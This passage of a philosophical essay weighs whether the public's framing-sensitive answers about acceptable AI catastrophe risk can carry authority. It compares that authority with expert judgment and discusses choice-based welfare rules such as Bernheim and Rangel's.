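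Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, reply that people's judgments of risk also reflect their idea of a good society. For example, someone who distrusts large companies and someone who admires entrepreneurs could read the same report about an AI laboratory and disagree about the danger. An agency that overrules one of them may also be taking a side on how much power companies should have. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that these worldviews also influence experts' assessments, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's views as products of bounded rationality.

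Sunstein answers that this cultural influence is itself a product of bounded rationality. People who cannot investigate every danger rely on those around them, so different groups come to hold different beliefs. Such a belief can still be false, and a family that thinks a river is safe because its neighbours do can lose its house in a flood.

This dispute is mainly about risk estimates. Under the authority claim, experts already make those estimates, so even if Sunstein is right about the public's errors, the public could still be the proper judge of how much risk to accept. Sunstein's critics support the authority claim less than they seem to. If people's values shape their estimates, a respondent who would tolerate only a 0.001% risk may be expressing distrust of AI companies rather than a view about how bad a catastrophe would be. If experts' values shape their forecasts, the claim's first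 premise, that experts are the best judges of probability, needs more defence than it usually gets.

Kahan and his co-authors also see a danger in their own position, which is that groups could use safety rules to impose their way of life on one another. *Fear of Democracy* says that expert cost-benefit analysis could prevent this by detaching the law from popular ideas of the ideal society, and that this might be the best argument for such analysis. The paper leaves open how to design procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews.

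### Is it an error to change an answer with the wording?

In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue that people should not trust their moral intuitions without further support. He concluded that these judgments are unreliable because they change with the wording of a dilemma and the order in which people read several dilemmas, neither of which makes a moral difference. On this view, someone who says "a 1% risk is acceptable" needs reasons for the figure beyond the feeling that it is acceptable.

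In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) accepts that unreliable intuitions need support but objects that Sinnott-Armstrong never measured how unreliable they are. A real framing effect can still leave most people's answers unchanged. In one experiment, people judged a man who lied about a defect in the car he was selling. When they first read that the buyer was a stranger, 88% thought that cheating a friend would be worse, compared with 66% when they read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the answers of about 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have given the same answer either way.

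On average, about 80% of judgments in the studies that Demaree-Cotton reviewed would have stayed the same under a different framing. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong, and framing effects of this size fall well below that threshold. The dilemmas in these studies were also strange and difficult, and people may be steadier about everyday moral questions.

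This defence works well for yes-or-no moral judgments but less well for acceptable-risk levels. If someone names a different limit under each of three wordings, at most one of those limits can be right. Demaree-Cotton also left out studies that asked people what they would choose, noting that such questions seem to produce larger framing effects than questions about what is morally right. Asking "Would you accept this risk?" is closer to asking people what they would choose than to asking what is morally right.

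A shift of 20 points can also change the result of a vote, even if most individuals are reliable. In another experiment that Demaree-Cotton cites, 66% of people considered a harmful act worse than a harmful omission when they read the cases in one order, and 39% did when they read them in the other. The order changed the majority view, even though about three-quarters of individuals would have given the same answer either way.

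The 80% is also an upper limit, because these studies compared different groups of people. Suppose 60% of one group accepts a risk and 40% of another group accepts it under a different wording. The new wording might change the answers of only 20% of people, all in the same direction. But the percentages would be the same if everyone who accepted the risk under the first wording refused it under the second, and everyone who refused it accepted it. Nobody's answer would then be stable.

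To find out, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

### What listeners learn from the wording

All of this assumes that the wording of a question is irrelevant. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that wording often matters because people choose their words for a reason. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are *information equivalent* only if a listener can learn nothing useful from the speaker's choice between them.

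People allocate more money to a research team when they read its success rate than when they read the equivalent failure rate. Sher and McKenzie's entry *Framing Effects* points out that speakers are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that impresses them. Readers who respond to the wording are picking up the speaker's opinion of the team, which is relevant to how much money it should get.

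The same can happen with AI. Imagine that a citizen thinks a government official is equally likely to be worried or relaxed about a project. A worried official would call it "a 1% chance of catastrophe" 80% of the time, and a relaxed one would do so 30% of the time. Otherwise they would say "a 99% chance of no catastrophe". After hearing the first description, the citizen should think that the official is worried with a probability of

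0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%.

After hearing the second description, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 22%. If the official knows more about AI than the citizen, it makes sense for the citizen to be more cautious after the first description.

A recent study supports the idea that framing effects can come from understanding language well. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave people a report that girls and boys are equally good at mathematics. "Girls do just as well as boys" hints that boys set the standard, while "boys do just as well as girls" hints that girls do. In two experiments with a total of 1,593 participants, people who were better at recognising such hints were more likely to judge the group presented as the standard to be naturally better at mathematics. Some people noticed the wording and discounted it when it matched a stereotype, so people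 can recognise a hint without believing it.

This explanation does not cover every kind of instability. The evidence in Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* is strong for descriptions of a single proportion, such as a survival rate, but less clear for choices between a gamble and a sure outcome, such as the disease problem. The students who based their prices on their social security numbers could not have learned anything about a keyboard from those digits.

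Even where the explanation works, it is a better defense of the respondents' reasoning than of the limits they state. A citizen may reasonably infer an official's opinion and adjust a limit accordingly, but the official has then had some influence on the answer. The survey results partly reflect the government's own opinion, so the government cannot accurately cite them as an independent expression of public values.

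Some philosophers go further and argue that a person can rationally value the same outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same thing. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king can sail to Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. He would rather obey the goddess who demands this than fail his fleet, but he would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act. Each description draws attention to a real reason, and a person who settled on one would ignore part of the situation.

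Someone could be torn in the same way between "a project that could end disease" and "a gamble with every child's life". It would be wrong to call this person confused, but the conflict gives no reason to treat either answer as final, and the person may have no single limit to report. The defence does not seem to apply to someone who accepts a "5 in 100" chance but refuses "1 in 20". Neither wording draws attention to a value that the other hides, and most people would probably want to correct the inconsistency if they noticed it.

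### The parity argument

Critics of public opinion usually propose giving the decision to experts. The parity argument is a response to that proposal:

1. Laypeople's answers about acceptable risk change with the wording of the question.
2. Answers that change in this way cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.
3. Experts' answers change in this way too.
4. Therefore neither laypeople's answers nor experts' answers can settle how much risk is acceptable.

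The argument is valid, but it does not support lay authority. Showing that experts' answers are also unstable does not make the public's answers more stable. A supporter of lay authority could reject the second premise and say that unstable answers can still carry authority. But then experts' answers could carry authority too, and the supporter would need another reason to prefer the public's, such as the fact that the public would bear the risk.

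A supporter of expert authority has to find a difference between the groups that makes the argument fail. Experts might give more stable answers, have clearer values to begin with, or be more accountable.

The evidence that experts give more stable answers than other people is weak. Doctors and patients in Geneva responded almost identically to changes of wording. In one dilemma in Demaree-Cotton's review, changing the order of two cases moved the answers of philosophers with PhDs in ethics by 21 points and those of people outside universities by 11. On a question about luck and punishment, however, the order made no difference to the ethicists. AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk moved much less than the public's, but the researchers were not shown a list of rare events, and nobody has tested the stability of the levels of risk they would accept.

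If a person's answers about acceptable risk are stable, that is some evidence that they reflect a value the person already held, but it doesn't show that other people should live by that value. Someone who answers "zero" to every question about acceptable risk is perfectly stable, but applying that standard would mean banning cars and aspirin.

Someone who has spent ten years thinking about AI catastrophe may have settled views that most people lack, but philosophers who said they already had stable opinions were as sensitive to framing as other philosophers. Even when experts have clear values, those values may be unusual. People who don't share an AI researcher's high hopes for the technology have no reason to defer to the researcher's limit on acceptable risk.

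Regulators are more accountable than people who answer a telephone survey, who don't have to explain their answers. A regulator who sets a limit has to publish reasons, and courts or legislators can overturn the limit. When the FDA made its cancer limit a hundred times looser, it explained why, and critics could dispute the explanation.

But accountability comes with a job, not with expertise alone. An AI researcher who fills in an online questionnaire is no more accountable than a plumber who does. An AI company's staff may know more than any regulator, but the developers that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had not documented how they set their own tolerances. Sunstein's proposal is also in some tension with accountability, because protecting an agency from politics makes it harder for voters to hold it responsible. At most, the difference in accountability supports giving the decision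 to accountable officials, who could be elected politicians with no technical training.

### Counting only what holds under every wording

Economists have asked how much they can learn from one person's inconsistent answers. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If the person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, this rule doesn't rank them.

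The rule depends on separating the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect what people choose but should not affect how anyone evaluates the result. Examples are the order of a list or an arbitrary number at the top of the page. In a questionnaire about AI risk, the option includes whether a project could kill thousands or everyone, while the use of percentages or "1 in *X*" is an ancillary condition.

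Imagine that a person names a limit of 1 in 10 million under one wording, 1 in 10,000 under another and 1% under a third. The benefits, the period and the alternative are the same each time. If the person's choices match these limits, they would decide about four projects as follows:

| Risk of the project | Limit of 1 in 10 million | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
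| 1 in 100 million | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 1 in a million | Refuse | Accept | Accept | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | None |
| 2% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

More generally, if the limits under *n* wordings are *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the person always accepts a risk *p* when

*p* < min(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ)

and always refuses it when

*p* > max(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ).

The limits of 1% and 1 in 10 million differ by a factor of 100,000, but the answers are still useful. If forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, this person would refuse it under all three wordings, so it doesn't matter which limit is right.

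When the alternative is to do nothing, the rule gives no verdict on a project with a risk of 1 in 1,000, or on one with a risk of 1 in a million. But if the two projects were otherwise identical, the person would presumably choose the safer one under any wording. "No verdict" therefore does not mean that the person is indifferent, and a government could know which version of a project they prefer without knowing whether they want either.

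Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's verdicts never form a cycle, so a planner who follows them cannot lose money step by step as some players in the gambling experiments did. They also prove that the rule never implies that people chose wrongly in a situation that counts as evidence, and that any other rule with this property yields fewer verdicts.

The rule is cautious about reaching verdicts, and adding wordings can only make it more so. If the person in the example names 5% under a fourth wording, the rule no longer rejects a 2% risk. Someone who wanted the project to go ahead could look for a wording soothing enough that people would accept almost any risk. Bernheim and Rangel recognise that if every conceivable situation counted, choices might conflict so often that they would give almost no guidance. They therefore let analysts exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people,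 but want analysts to disclose these exclusions and justify them by objective criteria where possible.

Some exclusions are easy to justify. If a person thinks that 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, the researcher can set aside that person's "1 in *X*" answers because they reflect a misunderstanding of arithmetic. It would be much harder to justify leaving out a wording that mentions future generations on the grounds that it makes people "too emotional".

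An option can also be hard to distinguish from its presentation. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner chose for the person. A car's colour would stay the same, but a voluntary risk becomes an imposed one when a regulator decides, and the surveys of the 1970s and 1980s suggested that people care about this difference. People's choices for themselves may therefore be a poor guide to what they would want a government to choose for everyone.

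The rule also works only if the forecast stays fixed. It produces a clear result for a stated risk of 2%, but may not for "the risk of AI" if the person's own estimate of that risk also changes with the format.

Extending the rule from one person to the public requires asking the same people more than once. Suppose 80% of one group refuses a 2% risk under one wording, and 70% of a different group refuses it under another. If the groups are alike, the share who would refuse under both wordings could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. With a third wording that 65% refuse, the guaranteed share falls to

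80% + 70% + 65% − 200% = 15%,

although all three surveys found a large majority against the risk. A government that wants to know how many people have a firm objection cannot work it out from separate polls.

### Is there a true number underneath?

An analyst who averages the three answers in the example, hoping that the distortions cancel out and leave the limit the person would give with undistorted judgment, will get very different results depending on the kind of average. The ordinary average is about 0.34%, while the geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by large factors, is about 1 in 22,000. The two are more than 70 times apart, and the analyst can't tell from the answers which is closer to what the person really wants.

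Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats each person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, as if removing the effects of wording, anchors and reference points would reveal an answer the person had known all along. It is quite possible that people have no such precise answer about acceptable AI risk.

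Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that economists can explain what they are doing without assuming an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns how well their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a person who notices a conflict between limits of 1% and 1 in 10,000 has a reason to revise at least one of them. This explains why people would want to correct inconsistent answers, but it doesn't determine the correction, because the person could become consistent by adopting either limit or a third one.

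Bernheim and Rangel's rule largely avoids the objection. Bernheim describes the approach as defining welfare in terms of choice itself, without relying on underlying objectives. The person in the example always refuses a 2% risk, whether or not they have a hidden limit of 0.34%. The objection applies only when analysts decide which wordings to leave out. They can justify dropping a wording by showing that people misread it. But to drop one because it "distorts people's true values", they would already have to know those values, which the survey was supposed to find out.

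### Authority over what?

Under the authority claim, the public could control several things, and unstable answers affect some more than others. If the public is to set a single number, such as a 0.1% limit on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, people's answers must be stable enough to distinguish that number from one a hundred times larger, and the answers of the person with three limits are not.

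Survey answers can be less stable if they are used to set a range of acceptable risk rather than a single level. The public could rule out every risk above the highest limit that most people give under any reasonable wording, and leave officials to decide about lower risks. The officials' decision would still be a value judgment, and they would have to defend it on grounds other than survey results.

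The public could also rank options. People might agree that a ten-year delay is better than an immediate release, or that an audited project is better than a secret one, even if they could not name an acceptable probability for any of them. But rankings can also depend on how people are asked. In the road-safety problem, people favoured one programme when they chose between the two and the other when they filled in a missing figure, so a ranking deserves authority only if it stays the same under such a change of method.

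People who would die in a catastrophe have a claim to a say in whether anyone risks it, even if they can't express their tolerance as a number. Elections likewise give voters power without requiring each of them to hold complete and consistent preferences, and few people think a badly worded referendum is a reason to abolish voting. People at risk could exercise their claim through representatives who compare actual proposals, publish their reasons and answer for the result.

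If theorists cannot work out which question wordings are fair, Bartels thinks we may have to settle for what the political scientist William Riker called an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto" over those in power. Voters can remove a government whose decisions they dislike without saying what limit they wanted. For most policies, being able to do so afterwards is enough, but a veto on the risk of extinction would be useful only if voters could use it before the system posing that risk was built.
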